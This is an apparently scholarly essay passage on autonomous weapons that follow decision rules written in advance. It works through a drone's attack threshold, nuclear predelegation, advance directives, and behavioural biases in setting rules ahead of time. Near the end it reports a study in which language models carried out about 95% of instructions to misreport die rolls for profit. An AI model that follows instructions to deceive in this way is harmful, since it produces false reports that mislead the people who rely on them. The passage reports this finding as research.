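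In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), Jon Elster models self-binding on Homer's Ulysses, who has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The case for following his earlier order is strong because he knows what will tempt him, knows the temptation will pass, and will be glad afterwards that the crew kept him tied. A commander may be in a similar position. Suppose a hostile boat sinks one of the ships at 17:00. In the morning the commander considered attacking a harmless boat nine times as bad as sparing a hostile one, but now, furious, considers it only twice as bad, which lowers the threshold for attacking from 0.90 to about 0.67. At 18:30 the drone puts the probability that another boat is hostile at 0.75. Attacking has an expected loss of 0.50 under the furious weights and 2.25 under the morning's weights, while holding fire has an expected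 loss of 0.75 under both. If the commander returns to the morning's weights the next day, a drone that kept to the 0.90 threshold will have done what the commander wanted both before and after the anger.

In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster withdrew his earlier comparison between Ulysses and the makers of constitutions, because people who write constitutions mostly bind others. The same is true of a commander who writes a drone's rule. The rule may bind a successor, and the people in the boats bear most of the risk if it is wrong.

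### A deterrence example

Self-binding can help most in deterrence, because a threat works only if the enemy expects the defender to carry it out. Suppose that a country would lose 100 in an attack, and that retaliating would add 50 to its losses through the fighting that follows. A government that decides after the attack compares a loss of 150 with a loss of 100 and doesn't retaliate. The enemy foresees this, and the chance of an attack in a given year is 10%. The country's expected annual loss is 0.10 × 100 = 10.

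Now suppose the government hands the decision to a machine that will certainly retaliate, and the enemy knows it. The chance of an attack falls to 2%, so the expected loss is 0.02 × 150 = 3. The government is better off because it can no longer make the choice that would be best for it after an attack.

The machine could also mistake something harmless for an attack and start a war. If the chance of this is 1% each year and the war would bring a loss of 900, the expected loss rises by 0.01 × 900 = 9, from 3 to 12. That is worse than the expected loss of 10 without automatic retaliation. The two policies have the same expected loss when 3 + 900q = 10, where q is the yearly chance of a false alarm, so q is about 0.8%. A country would need to know its false-alarm rate very precisely to tell 0.7% from 0.9%, and it can't learn the rate from experience if each error starts a war.

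The benefit also disappears if the enemy doesn't know about the machine. The chance of an attack then stays at 10%, and the expected loss is 0.10 × 150 = 15 even without false alarms. Johnson, in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, expects nuclear states to find it difficult to demonstrate an automatic commitment before a crisis. He uses the strategist Herman Kahn's image of a game of chicken, in which one driver tears out the steering wheel but can't throw it out of the window for the other driver to see. Johnson also expects machines to be worse than people at recognising an enemy who wants to back down, because that enemy may also be displaying resolve.

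Keeping a person involved may be a better compromise. Suppose an officer checks each alarm and catches nine out of ten false ones, which reduces the expected loss from false alarms from 9 to 0.9. The enemy suspects that the officer might hesitate, so the chance of an attack is 5% instead of 2%. If the officer would in fact retaliate, the expected loss is 0.05 × 150 + 0.9 = 8.4, which is lower than with the machine or with no retaliation. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, however, the machine's expected loss would be only 3.9, making it the better choice.

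This argument barely applies to the anchorage commander. Stopping a hostile boat protects the ships, so the commander will still want to do it at dusk without being forced. The disagreement is about how much risk to impose on a boat that may be harmless. A fixed threshold might deter some attackers if they knew about it, but that would be a stronger reason to announce the drone's presence than to ignore the commander.

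### Nuclear orders written in advance

Governments with nuclear weapons have faced this choice because they fear that an enemy's first strike will kill the people authorised to respond. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes how President Eisenhower gave a few senior commanders authority to use nuclear weapons without asking him. He approved the general authorisation in May 1957, and officials worked on the detailed instructions until May 1960. The instructions covered nuclear attacks on the United States and major assaults on large American forces abroad, when commanders had no time or no way to reach higher authorities. They sometimes allowed commanders to use nuclear weapons first, although Eisenhower had reservations about this.

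When Eisenhower reviewed a draft in June 1958, he objected that delegating to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". He repeatedly tightened the wording so that no commander would assume the authority because of an accident or bad information. He also had Thomas Gates, the deputy defense secretary, meet the commanders to make sure they agreed on the "letter and spirit" of the text. The authority lasted only until a commander could communicate with the president or whoever was acting in his place, so the earlier instruction applied only while nobody could find out the president's current wishes.

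That condition was easier to meet than it sounds. Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, regularly lost contact with Washington and so held the authority for part of every day. He gave similar authority to subordinates, who also regularly lost contact with his headquarters in Hawaii. The anchorage drone's radio failure at 16:00 could be just as ordinary.

It also mattered whether an instruction could be reversed. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* reproduces instructions from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services. They told the commander to warn crews flying to retaliate that he might recall them before they reached their targets. A later wish could still prevail after the earlier instruction had taken effect. Air defence allowed less time, and the National Security Archive describes presidents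 as willing to authorise almost automatic use of nuclear weapons against incoming bombers.

The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for the same purpose. The head of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that it exists and works, according to Johnson, who adds that its capabilities are unknown. The fullest accounts come from former Soviet officers, several of whom spoke to the journalist David Hoffman for *The Dead Hand* (2009). They said leaders would switch the system on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the leadership, the decision to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. Soviet planners had considered a fully automatic version and rejected it.

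Valery Yarynich, who worked on Perimeter, argued that the system made a hasty launch less likely. Leaders who received a doubtful warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if they died. In the deterrence example, this would reduce the 1% chance of a false alarm. But the Soviet government kept Perimeter secret and so gave up much of the deterrence a known commitment could have provided.

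Each British prime minister handwrites four identical "letters of last resort", one for each of the country's nuclear-armed submarines. Il Post's *Quattro lettere su cosa fare in caso di attacco nucleare* (2026) lists this among Andy Burnham's first tasks in office. A submarine's commander opens the letter only if a nuclear attack on the United Kingdom has killed both the prime minister and the person chosen to decide in the prime minister's place. No government has ever published a letter, but according to scholars it can order retaliation, forbid it, tell the commander to follow an ally's directions, or leave the decision to the commander. Forces News gives the same four choices but names the United States and Australia as the possible allies, while Il Post names the United States and Canada.

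A new prime minister's letters replace the old ones, which officials destroy unopened. The previous instructions remain in force until the new letters arrive, which The London Economic notes is especially important for the submarine on patrol during the handover. Robin Butler, who briefed John Major and Tony Blair as cabinet secretary, recalled that both took time to think before deciding. By contrast, the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* reports that declassified documents suggest Presidents Kennedy and Johnson continued Eisenhower's instructions. Without a practice like Britain's, which makes every new leader decide personally, an inherited instruction can survive simply because nobody cancels it.

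| | When it applies | Who makes the last decision | What ends it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eisenhower's instructions | A major attack, with no time or no way to reach the president | A senior commander | Contact with the president or a stand-in |
| Perimeter, as former officers describe it | Leaders have switched it on, nuclear weapons have exploded, and contact is lost | Officers in a bunker | Leaders switch it off |
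| Letters of last resort | An attack has killed the prime minister and the chosen deputy | The submarine's commander, if the letter leaves it open | The next prime minister's letters |
| Anchorage drone | A boat in the area rates above 0.90 | Nobody | The clock reaches 20:00 |

Because the letters are secret, a prime minister can threaten retaliation in public and forbid it in the letter, which isn't possible with a visible machine. If the enemy believes the threat, the chance of an attack in the earlier example stays at 2%, but the loss after an attack is 100 instead of 150, so the expected loss is 2 instead of 3. Denis Healey, a former defence secretary, said in a BBC documentary that he would have found it very difficult to agree to using a nuclear weapon. A government can therefore maintain a threat for years without its members knowing whether they would carry it out.

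In all three nuclear arrangements, people carry out the last step, and they can refuse. Johnson says nuclear states generally agree that they shouldn't hand launch decisions to machines. He thinks authoritarian governments may be more tempted to do so than democracies, because a leader who fears a coup may trust a machine more than his own officers. Such a leader would want to eliminate his subordinates' ability to refuse.

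### The advance control directive

In *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt (2023) proposes an advance control directive, a document in which a commander authorises what an autonomous system may do during a period when nobody can intervene. The directive is meant to help the commander make these decisions carefully enough to remain responsible for them. Devitt argues that if using an autonomous weapon is justified in a given case, a directive should explain why and make somebody accountable. She doesn't argue that any particular weapon is justified.

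Devitt's model is the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatment they would want if they became unable to decide. These documents emerged in the 1970s, mainly so that people near death could refuse unwanted treatment such as tube feeding. For a directive to be valid, the patient must be mentally capable, adequately informed and free from pressure. It carries more legal weight if it follows sustained conversations with medical experts. Devitt applies the same standards to commanders. If the staff didn't tell the anchorage commander that fishing boats often go out at dusk, the commander's approval of the 0.90 threshold would not be properly informed.

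Devitt also observes that people can feel responsible for actions with delayed results, as a gardener does for a harvest six months after planting. A commander could therefore plausibly take responsibility at 07:00 for an attack at 18:30, as long as they had thought about that attack beforehand.

The necessary thinking happens during what Devitt calls advance control planning. She bases it on the military historian Martin van Creveld's eight functions of command, which range from collecting information to monitoring results. The commander rehearses all eight in simulation. Military units collect information on their own forces, the enemy, the weather and the terrain, and engineers build a digital model of the area. A team of commanders, lawyers, decision scientists and technical and operational experts then works through scenarios. The team slows down very fast events, such as a cyber-attack,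 so that people can examine each decision, and speeds up slow ones so that nobody loses concentration. It chooses the machine's options, the conditions that trigger them and the sequence of actions, then checks that the machine has received its orders and interpreted them correctly. The team makes further adjustments based on the simulation results.

During the mission, the machine performs the same functions with live data. It compares the situation with the scenarios in the directive, checks for differences from the information it was given, acts within its limits, and keeps a record to send when contact returns. The team uses that record to plan the next directive.

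A rehearsal could have helped the anchorage commander. Simulation staff could have compressed the patrol into half an hour and shown the commander a dozen unlit boats at dusk, some carrying attackers and others fishermen. If the ratio of 9 to 1 had felt wrong after the simulated drone sank a fishing boat, the commander could have changed it before the real drone took off.

Devitt lists nine indicative contents for the directive and leaves the details to each country.

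| Content | What the anchorage directive might include |
| --- | --- |
| General description of the system | The drone's speed, range, sensors and weak points |
| Assurances about the operating conditions | The weather and light in which its estimates are reliable |
| Authorised missions and their parameters | Guard the ships until 20:00 and attack contacts above 0.90 |
| Governance frameworks and legal obligations | Distinction, proportionality and the rules of engagement |
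| The commander's goals, risk preferences, values and direction | No hostile craft reaches the ships, and the ratio is 9 to 1 |
| Lines of responsibility | The manufacturer answers for functions it designed, the commander for behaviour he or she authorised |
| Safety processes and procedures | What the drone does if a camera fails |
| Handling and recovery of a damaged system | Who collects the drone if it comes down in the water |
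| Records for review after the mission | Images, estimates and the reason for every shot |

The fifth item is particularly useful because a reviewer can ask whether the commander still agrees with the written ratio and explanation. But no item on the list covers how long the directive lasts or who may withdraw it. A commander could include both under the mission's parameters, but they should have separate entries in a document meant to remain in force after contact with its author is lost.

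Devitt concedes that there is "a wealth of evidence" that advance care directives fail to affect the outcomes that matter. Patients' choices near the end of life change rapidly with their condition, and people find it very difficult to discuss the possibilities in enough depth. She warns militaries to take this seriously, since war is also confusing and unpredictable. She replies that designers can limit a machine to a few functions for which planning is feasible, and that the machine can't change its mind about the agreement. The first point is a good argument for narrow missions, such as her example of robots that search tunnels for trapped miners. The second is less reassuring, because the commander may have a change of mind while the machine still follows the earlier instructions.

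### How stable patients' choices are

Auriemma, Nguyen and colleagues (2014), in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, reviewed studies that had asked the same people about their end-of-life wishes more than once. In 17 of the 24 studies for which they could calculate stability, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. Seriously ill patients and people in hospital generally had more stable preferences than older adults without a serious illness. Preferences were also generally more stable among people who had taken part in advance care planning. Wishes to refuse a treatment were usually more stable than wishes to receive one. Nine studies examined whether preferences changed with health and found no consistent link.

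The studies differed too much in their questions, methods and intervals for Auriemma and colleagues to calculate an overall rate. Still, the results give some support to Devitt's emphasis on planning, although people who already know what they want may be more willing to plan. If commanders resemble patients, a prohibition such as "never fire close to the quay" may also last longer than permission to attack. That is a guess, since the studies covered people's preferences about their own treatment, not about using force against others.

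The older an instruction is, the more likely it is to be outdated. Suppose 30% of a commander's choices would change over a year, at a steady pace. Only about 0.1% would change in a day, so an instruction from 07:00 would almost always be current at 18:30. Over a six-month patrol, about 16% would change. But preferences in war don't change at a steady pace. The Israeli military, for example, rewrote its limits on civilian deaths within hours of the attack of 7 October 2023. A short mission therefore reduces the risk of acting on an outdated preference only if nothing happens during the mission to change that preference.

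Whether doctors follow a directive is a separate question. In *Advance Directives and Outcomes of Surrogate Decision Making before Death* (2010), Silveira, Kim and Langa used interviews with relatives and others who had known older Americans before they died. Among patients who could no longer decide for themselves and had left written wishes, 83% of those who had asked for limited care received it, and 97% of those who had asked for only comfort care received that. These rates are more encouraging than Devitt's summary of the evidence. But because the interviews took place after the patients died, they couldn't show whether patients still wanted what they had written. A drone would score close to 100% on the same test, because following written instructions is the easy part for a machine.

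### Past wishes and present interests

Even reliable evidence about stability wouldn't settle whether an earlier instruction or a later wish should count when they conflict. Philosophers of medicine have debated this using the case of Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student described in 1991. She could no longer follow the books she read, but she seemed remarkably happy. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asks what doctors should do if a patient like her had, while healthy, signed a document refusing life-saving treatment in that condition.

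Dworkin would follow the document. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich or a walk, from critical interests, which concern what a person believes makes a life good as a whole. Margo still has experiential interests but can no longer form or revise a view of her whole life, so her earlier view is the only one she has. Respecting her autonomy therefore means following it.

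Rebecca Dresser disagreed in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). The healthy Margo could not know what living with dementia would be like, and once she was ill she could no longer reconsider. Many people also don't think of their lives as a single story that needs the right ending. Dresser would give much more weight to the patient as she is now, who enjoys her days and would benefit from the treatment.

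Under either view, the case for following the earlier wish, made at noon, is weaker for the anchorage commander than for Margo. Dworkin gives priority to the earlier wish because the patient has lost the ability to form a new one. At dusk, the commander can still think clearly and has lost only a radio link. A competent patient may cancel a directive at any time, and a doctor who couldn't reach the patient by phone would not conclude that the patient's present wishes had stopped mattering. Dresser's point about ignorance also applies, since at noon the commander has not seen the boat. Dworkin's reasoning would support the earlier wish only if rage or exhaustion had seriously impaired the commander's judgment.

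A patient's directive also concerns the patient's own body, whereas the commander's authorises force against other people, who have not agreed to it. This is a good reason to treat a later wish for restraint differently from a later wish to attack more freely. If at dusk the commander wants to hold fire, that wish should normally prevail, because a mistaken attack harms others and can't be reversed. But the noon limit should normally prevail if the commander, in anger, wants to lower the threshold for attacking.

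The evacuees who board a ship in the afternoon are a harder case, because the commander may then want a lower threshold without being angry. It helps to ask what the commander would have chosen at noon knowing about the evacuees. If the commander would have chosen a lower threshold, the earlier and later wishes don't conflict, and the only obstacles to lowering it are the legal minimum and the lack of a radio.

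### The freedom not to fire

In *Programmed to Obey*, international law specialists Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky (2025) object to settling the matter in advance at all. They assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons can follow the law of war as well as people or better. But they argue that the law permits soldiers to attack lawful targets without obliging them to. A human can decline for any reason, and they consider this freedom essential to human dignity and to keeping some humanity in war.

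Shany and Shereshevsky's main example comes from George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War. An enemy soldier ran along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell could lawfully have shot him but didn't, partly because a man holding up his trousers seemed to him a fellow creature and not a "Fascist". Shany and Shereshevsky argue that a weapon acting without human control removes the attacker's chance to relent and the target's hope that he will. They also fear that such weapons would use all the force the law allows against every lawful target, whereas human armies use it selectively.

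Heller, who criticizes arguments from human uniqueness, points out that anyone who counts the soldiers who show mercy must also count those who deliberately kill civilians. Shany and Shereshevsky answer that their case rests on choice itself, whatever the motive, and doesn't assume that emotions make soldiers kinder on balance. They accept that a weapon that dramatically reduced harm might be justified despite the loss of choice. They also accept that a machine that copied human restraint would weaken their argument about the law, but they doubt that it would restore human agency, since its restraint would also follow a script. They see few signs that states plan to build such a machine.

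The best reply is that a commander can decide in advance when to refuse. The threshold formula in this example has so far assigned no loss to killing a hostile crew. A commander who regrets those deaths can assign them a loss of K. Attacking then has an expected loss of p × K + (1 − p) × C, and the threshold becomes C / (B + C − K), as long as K is smaller than B. With B at 1, C at 9 and K at 0.5, the threshold rises from 0.90 to about 0.947, so the drone does not attack the boat it gives a 0.92 probability of being hostile. The commander could also forbid attacks on boats that have turned back towards the shore, even where the law would allow them. A drone with these rules would consistently use less force than the law permits, even in situations where a frightened human crew might not.

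The value of unpredictability is also doubtful. If an engineer programmed the drone to spare one lawful target in twenty at random, the outcome would no longer be fixed and each target could hope to be spared, but hardly anyone would call the drone more humane. Orwell's decision matters because he responded to something about the man in front of him. The argument from choice may also rule out too much. A sailor who lays a sea mine gives up the chance to relent long before a ship arrives, yet the law regulates mines without banning them all.

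These replies don't fully answer the objection. Commanders can write down only the kinds of mercy they think of beforehand, and nobody drafting orders in Spain would have included a clause about trousers. A lieutenant in a patrol boat might notice a man in the approaching boat bailing water with his hat and decide to wait another minute. A drone with no rule for that would treat him only as part of a contact rated at 0.92.

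## Biases in people who write rules ahead of time

A commander who writes a drone's rule at 07:00 has to state how bad it would be to sink a fishing boat before any boat has appeared. Psychologists and economists have found that people tend to make systematic errors when they answer questions like this, and some of those errors would shift the drone's threshold in a predictable direction. Most of the participants in these studies were civilians, many of them students, with little or no money at stake. The results are therefore better evidence of which errors to look for than of how large they would be in a war.

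### Predicting one's own state of mind

The hot-cold empathy gap is the difficulty people have, when calm, in predicting what they will want when afraid, angry or in pain, and in predicting, when in those states, what they will want once calm. In 1984 the psychologist Jay Christensen-Szalanski observed it when he asked a small group of women about anaesthesia for childbirth, the situation that had interested Schelling. A month before the birth, they generally preferred to avoid anaesthesia. During active labour their preferences shifted towards pain relief, and a month after the birth they had shifted back.

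George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin turned the gap into a formula in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003). They assume that people know in which direction their tastes will change but underestimate how far:

predicted value = (1 − α) × value in the future state + α × value in the present state.

If α is 0, the prediction is perfect. If α is 1, people assume they will always want what they want now.

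One experiment they drew on asked about 200 office workers in Amsterdam to choose a snack for delivery a week later. Some chose while hungry and others just after eating, and the snack would arrive at a time of day when they were likely to be either hungry or full. Among workers who chose while hungry and would be hungry at delivery, 78% picked an unhealthy snack, compared with 26% of those who were full at both times. Among those who chose while full but would be hungry at delivery, 56% did. That is 30 of the 52 percentage points separating the first two groups, which corresponds very roughly to an α of 0.4.

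Suppose the anchorage commander's weights are 9 to 1 when calm and would be 2 to 1 after seeing a ship sink. With an α of 0.4, a calm commander who tries to predict the angry weights gets 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 9 = 4.8 to 1, which gives a threshold of about 0.83 instead of 0.67. That error may do little harm, since there are good reasons not to use the angry weights anyway. The opposite error is worse. A commander who writes the rule just after an attack, for a patrol that will take place once everyone is calm, gets 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.2 to 1. This lowers the threshold from 0.9 to about 0.86, so the drone attacks a boat rated at 0.88 that the calm commander would have spared.

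The Israeli military wrote its order of 7 October 2023 in conditions where projection bias should be strong. Projection bias could explain the partial tightening a month later, but so could several other things, including a change in the military situation.

### Losses and small probabilities

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and weigh losses more heavily. In 1992 they fitted a later version to the choices of 25 graduate students and found that a loss counted about 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size.

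The effect on the drone depends on what the commander counts as a loss. If both a sunk ship and a dead fishing crew count as losses, the 2.25 applies to both and cancels out. But if a commander responsible for the ships counts only a sunk ship as a loss and sees the crew's survival as a possible gain, B rises from 1 to 2.25 while C stays at 9, and the threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.80.

The reference point can also depend on someone's job. Winger (2017), in *Prospect Theory and Civil–Military Conflict*, argues that civilian and military authorities may see the same crisis from different reference points because they have different responsibilities, and so recommend different actions. His example is the killing of two American officers in the Korean demilitarised zone in 1976. A minister's staff and a naval staff could choose different weights for the anchorage even if they agreed on the facts.

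Wording alone can move the reference point. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked participants to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group read the options in terms of lives saved, and 72% preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Another group read the same options in terms of deaths, and 78% preferred the gamble.

Prospect theory also says that people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. Vis and Kuijpers (2018), in *Prospect theory and foreign policy decision-making*, complain that studies of foreign policy typically ignore this part of the theory. It matters a good deal for a threshold. In the 1992 version, the weight people give to a probability p is

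w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

where γ was about 0.69 for losses. A boat rated at 0.92 has an 8% chance of being harmless, and by this formula the 8% feels like 15% while the 92% feels like 80%. With weights of 9 and 1, attacking then seems to have an expected loss of about 1.34 and holding fire about 0.80, so the commander would hold fire. The felt threshold is about 0.96.

This bias therefore makes a commander who judges by feel more cautious than their own weights require. It would also mislead an engineer who infers the weights from the commander's choices. A threshold of 0.96 implies a ratio of 24 to 1, so the engineer would store that ratio even though the commander believes the right ratio is 9 to 1. Asking for the weights separately and having software multiply them by the probabilities avoids this problem, as long as the commander's stated weights are reliable.

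### How many lives, and harm by inaction

People's stated weights are often too insensitive to the number of lives involved. In experiments published in 1997, David Fetherstonhaugh, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a grant of $10 million. If the disease threatened 15,000 people, the median answer was 9,000. If it threatened 290,000, the median was 100,000. Participants required about eleven times as many lives saved for the same grant when each life was a smaller share of the total at risk.

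Suppose the commander set C at 9 with a fishing crew of three in mind. For a boat with twelve people aboard, counting each life equally would make C 36 and the threshold about 0.973. A commander asked only about the larger boat might say 12, which would lower the threshold to 0.923 and let the drone attack at 0.95. The same insensitivity can also give too little weight to the larger group when it is on the ships, making the drone too passive. With C at 20 and the 490 evacuees aboard, a commander who guessed 10 for B instead of calculating 50 would set the threshold at 0.667 instead of 0.286.

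People also tend to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by doing nothing. Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron (1990) asked people to imagine a disease that would kill ten in every 10,000 children and a vaccine that would prevent it but kill some children itself. Many refused the vaccine even when it would kill fewer than ten. Someone who would accept at most five deaths from the vaccine counts each of those deaths as heavily as two from the disease. If the same bias led the anchorage commander to double C from 9 to 18, the threshold would rise from 0.90 to about 0.947.

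Later studies disagree about how common this is. A 2022 meta-analysis by Siu Kit Yeung, Tijen Yay and Gilad Feldman, covering 21 samples, found a moderate average effect that was stronger for judgments of blame than for decisions, with some signs of publication bias. Whether this is an error is also debatable. The law forbids attacks on civilians but doesn't require a commander to prevent every enemy attack, and many moral traditions hold that killing is worse than failing to save. The doubled weight counts as a bias only if the commander would reject it after seeing it. Delegation may also weaken the effect, because no person has to fire at 18:30. A commander who would hesitate to fire on a boat that might not be hostile may feel less responsible for a shot that follows from a number typed that morning.

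### How the question is put

The answers also depend on the form of the question. Sally Blount and Max Bazerman tested this in 1996 with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other player rejects the split. The median was $5.00 among participants who had to name the smallest share of $10 they would accept, and $2.50 among those who accepted or refused each of a series of specific offers (described in Brandts and Charness, 2011, *The strategy versus the direct-response method*).

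Naming a threshold for the drone resembles the first task, and judging a series of boats resembles the second. A commander could say that the drone must be 95% sure (a threshold of 0.95), that one harmless boat in every hundred borderline attacks would be tolerable (0.99), and that hitting a harmless boat is five times as bad as sparing a hostile one (about 0.83). None of these thresholds is obviously the commander's real preference, which may not be precise enough to single one out.

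### Choosing in advance and choosing live

In experimental economics, the strategy method closely resembles writing a delegated decision rule. A player states a response to every possible move by the other player beforehand, and the experimenter carries out whichever one applies. Under the direct-response method, the player sees the other player's move and then responds. If people had stable preferences and made no mistakes, the two methods would give the same results.

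People usually make the same choice in advance as they do in the moment. Brandts and Charness found 29 comparisons of the two, of which 16 showed no difference, four showed a clear one and nine were mixed. In several experiments, people could revise their advance choices once they knew the actual situation, but few did. Only two of 63 participants did so in a study of insurance, and 15% did in a game about trust. However, the delays in these experiments were short, and nothing frightening happened before people could revise their choices.

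Punishment was the exception. In one of the surveyed experiments, a player could pay to punish a partner who had sent a misleading message and then acted selfishly. Players who decided in advance punished 28% of the time, compared with 56% for those who decided live. In another experiment, where punishment was cheap, the rates were 0% and 42%. The difference was in the same direction in all five studies of punishment or rejection. If that carried over to the anchorage, a rule written at 07:00 would call for less retaliation than the commander would want at dusk. The rule might let a boat go that had fired on the ships and then turned away, while the commander who had watched the attack might want to pursue it.

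But experiments in *Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People's Interests Are Represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) found the reverse, with people who decided in advance more likely to reject unfair offers than people who responded live. The largest test, an online experiment with more than 8,000 participants reported in *Strategy vs. direct-response method* (2026), found no apparent difference between the two methods in how often people rewarded cooperation or rejected unfair offers. Those who chose in advance were less likely to reject fair offers or reward selfish behaviour, which the researchers interpret as making fewer mistakes. *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025) also found no significant difference in cooperation between the two methods.

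The size of the 2026 study is a good reason to trust it over the older results on rejecting unfair offers, so choosing in advance probably doesn't make ordinary people reliably harsher or more lenient. It may make them more consistent, which would mean a higher β with the same weights in the choice model used earlier. But the study's neutrally worded games were not designed to make anyone angry, so it is weaker evidence about a commander who has just lost a ship.

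The format in which people state a choice in advance can affect what they choose, even when the formats are logically equivalent. In *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025) used a game in which two players take turns either to pass, which usually makes the pot grow, or to take the larger share and end the game. The same people played six versions in three ways: live, by writing down a decision for every turn, and by giving only the turn at which they would stop. They stopped later when they gave only a stopping point. The full plans matched live play in five of the six versions.

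The researchers tested whether this happens because players expect some opponents to choose at random. An opponent with three turns who tosses a coin at each one will stop at the first turn half the time. An opponent who picks at random from four plans (stop at the first, second or third turn, or never) will stop at the first turn only a quarter of the time, so passing looks safer. This explanation depends on having to guess an opponent's behaviour, so it may not apply to a simple threshold. But a threshold of 0.90, much like a stopping point, settles many decisions at once, and the commander might not agree with all of them if they were written out.

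### Giving instructions to a machine

In experiments by de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, people who programmed an agent to make offers in the ultimatum game offered more than people who dealt with the other player directly. They also offered more in a variant where rejection was symbolic and cost the proposer nothing, so fear of rejection can't be the whole explanation. Deciding in advance without a machine had a similar effect on how people responded to unfair offers, which suggests the timing mattered more than the machine.

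de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019), in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, extended the work to self-driving cars. Carne, in *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition*, describes the design. Across five experiments, 1,225 volunteers decided whether to run a car's air conditioning for their own comfort or leave it off for the sake of the environment. They cooperated more when they programmed the car beforehand, even if they could reprogram it along the way, and the effect also appeared in an abstract version without cars. The researchers' explanation is that programming makes selfish short-term rewards less prominent. *The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation* also found more cooperation among people who programmed a vehicle in advance. In the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines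 Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making*, Gratch says that the team had expected machines to make people more selfish.

A different kind of experiment supported that expectation. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues had participants privately roll a die ten times and report the results. Participants earned one cent per point reported, so someone who always reported a six earned 60 cents. Some reported the results themselves, while others instructed a machine to report for them. In the first study, with 597 participants, the form of the instructions made a large difference.

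| Who reported, and how | What the participant did | Share who were honest | Closest equivalent in the anchorage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The participant | Reported each roll | About 95% | The commander decides about each boat |
| A machine following explicit rules | Set the number to report for each possible roll | About 75% | Attack above 0.90 |
| A machine learning from examples | Chose one of three sets of training data | About 50% | Copy last season's decisions |
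| A machine pursuing a goal | Set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% | Set a dial between avoiding mistakes and protecting the ships |

In a second study, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty followed the same pattern. In a later study, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, and about a quarter asked for some cheating, a similar share to that with explicit rules.

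Köbis and colleagues attribute this to people feeling worse about cheating when they have to ask for it explicitly. Someone who writes "if the roll is 2, report 6" has to admit to lying, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine. The dial also had seven settings, while there were only three sets of examples, so careless participants had more ways to end up short of complete honesty with the dial. That could explain part of the difference, but hardly the drop from 95% to 75% with explicit rules.

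Vague instructions would probably lower the drone's threshold for attacking. A commander who would never write "attack boats that are 60% likely to be hostile" might turn a dial most of the way towards protecting the ships, or approve training data from an aggressive crew, and get the same behaviour. This is another argument for explicit rules, besides a lawyer being able to read them.

The car and die experiments seem to conflict, since programming a machine made people more generous in the first and less honest in the second. One difference is that the car game made the harm from selfish driving plain, while misreporting a die roll had no visible victim. Writing a targeting rule is more like the car experiments if the commander pictures the people in the boats, and more like the die experiments if the commander sees them only as an error rate. No experiment described here tests that comparison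 directly.

The machines were also more likely than people to follow instructions to cheat. Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out about 95% in the die task and 60% in a similar task about taxes. Newer models may behave differently, but the anchorage drone only applies a threshold, so it has no way to refuse.

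### Officers and other professionals

Training and experience don't seem to remove framing effects. In 1982 Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. When the statistics were about survival, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% when they were about deaths. Doctors were affected about as much as patients.

*When Do Their Casualties Count?* (Roblyer, 2009) is the closest study to the commander's problem. In two experiments, American military officers and civilian defence staff decided whether to approve an airstrike. Roblyer varied the value of the target, the expected number of civilian casualties, and whether participants believed their side was winning or losing. More valuable targets and lower casualty estimates increased support for the strike. Participants who believed their side was losing were less sensitive to civilian harm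 and more likely to attack, but only in the hardest cases, where the target was valuable and many civilians were likely to die.

Roblyer found the same pattern in attacks that Israeli officials approved against Palestinians over six years of the second Intifada. These historical data are weaker evidence of a bias than the experiments, because a losing side may really have more to gain from hitting a target. The experiments held the described target constant, although participants could still have reasoned that it mattered more in a losing war. In the anchorage, a gloomy briefing about the wider campaign could lead a commander to choose a lower threshold, even if it contained no news about small boats.

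Professionals also react to numbers differently from words. Jeffrey Friedman, Jennifer Lerner and Richard Zeckhauser (2017) gave national security professionals assessments with probabilities written either as figures or as phrases. Those who saw figures were less willing to support risky action and more interested in gathering information. But when the professionals estimated probabilities themselves, using figures made them more overconfident. A display that shows 0.92 might therefore encourage a commander to look more closely, but the commander's own estimate of how many boats are hostile might be too confident.

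These studies give reason to expect framing effects in officers, but much less reason to apply the exact percentages from snack choices or die rolls to a weapon. None of them ran the most relevant test, which would have officers write a rule in advance and then face the same case live under threat.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

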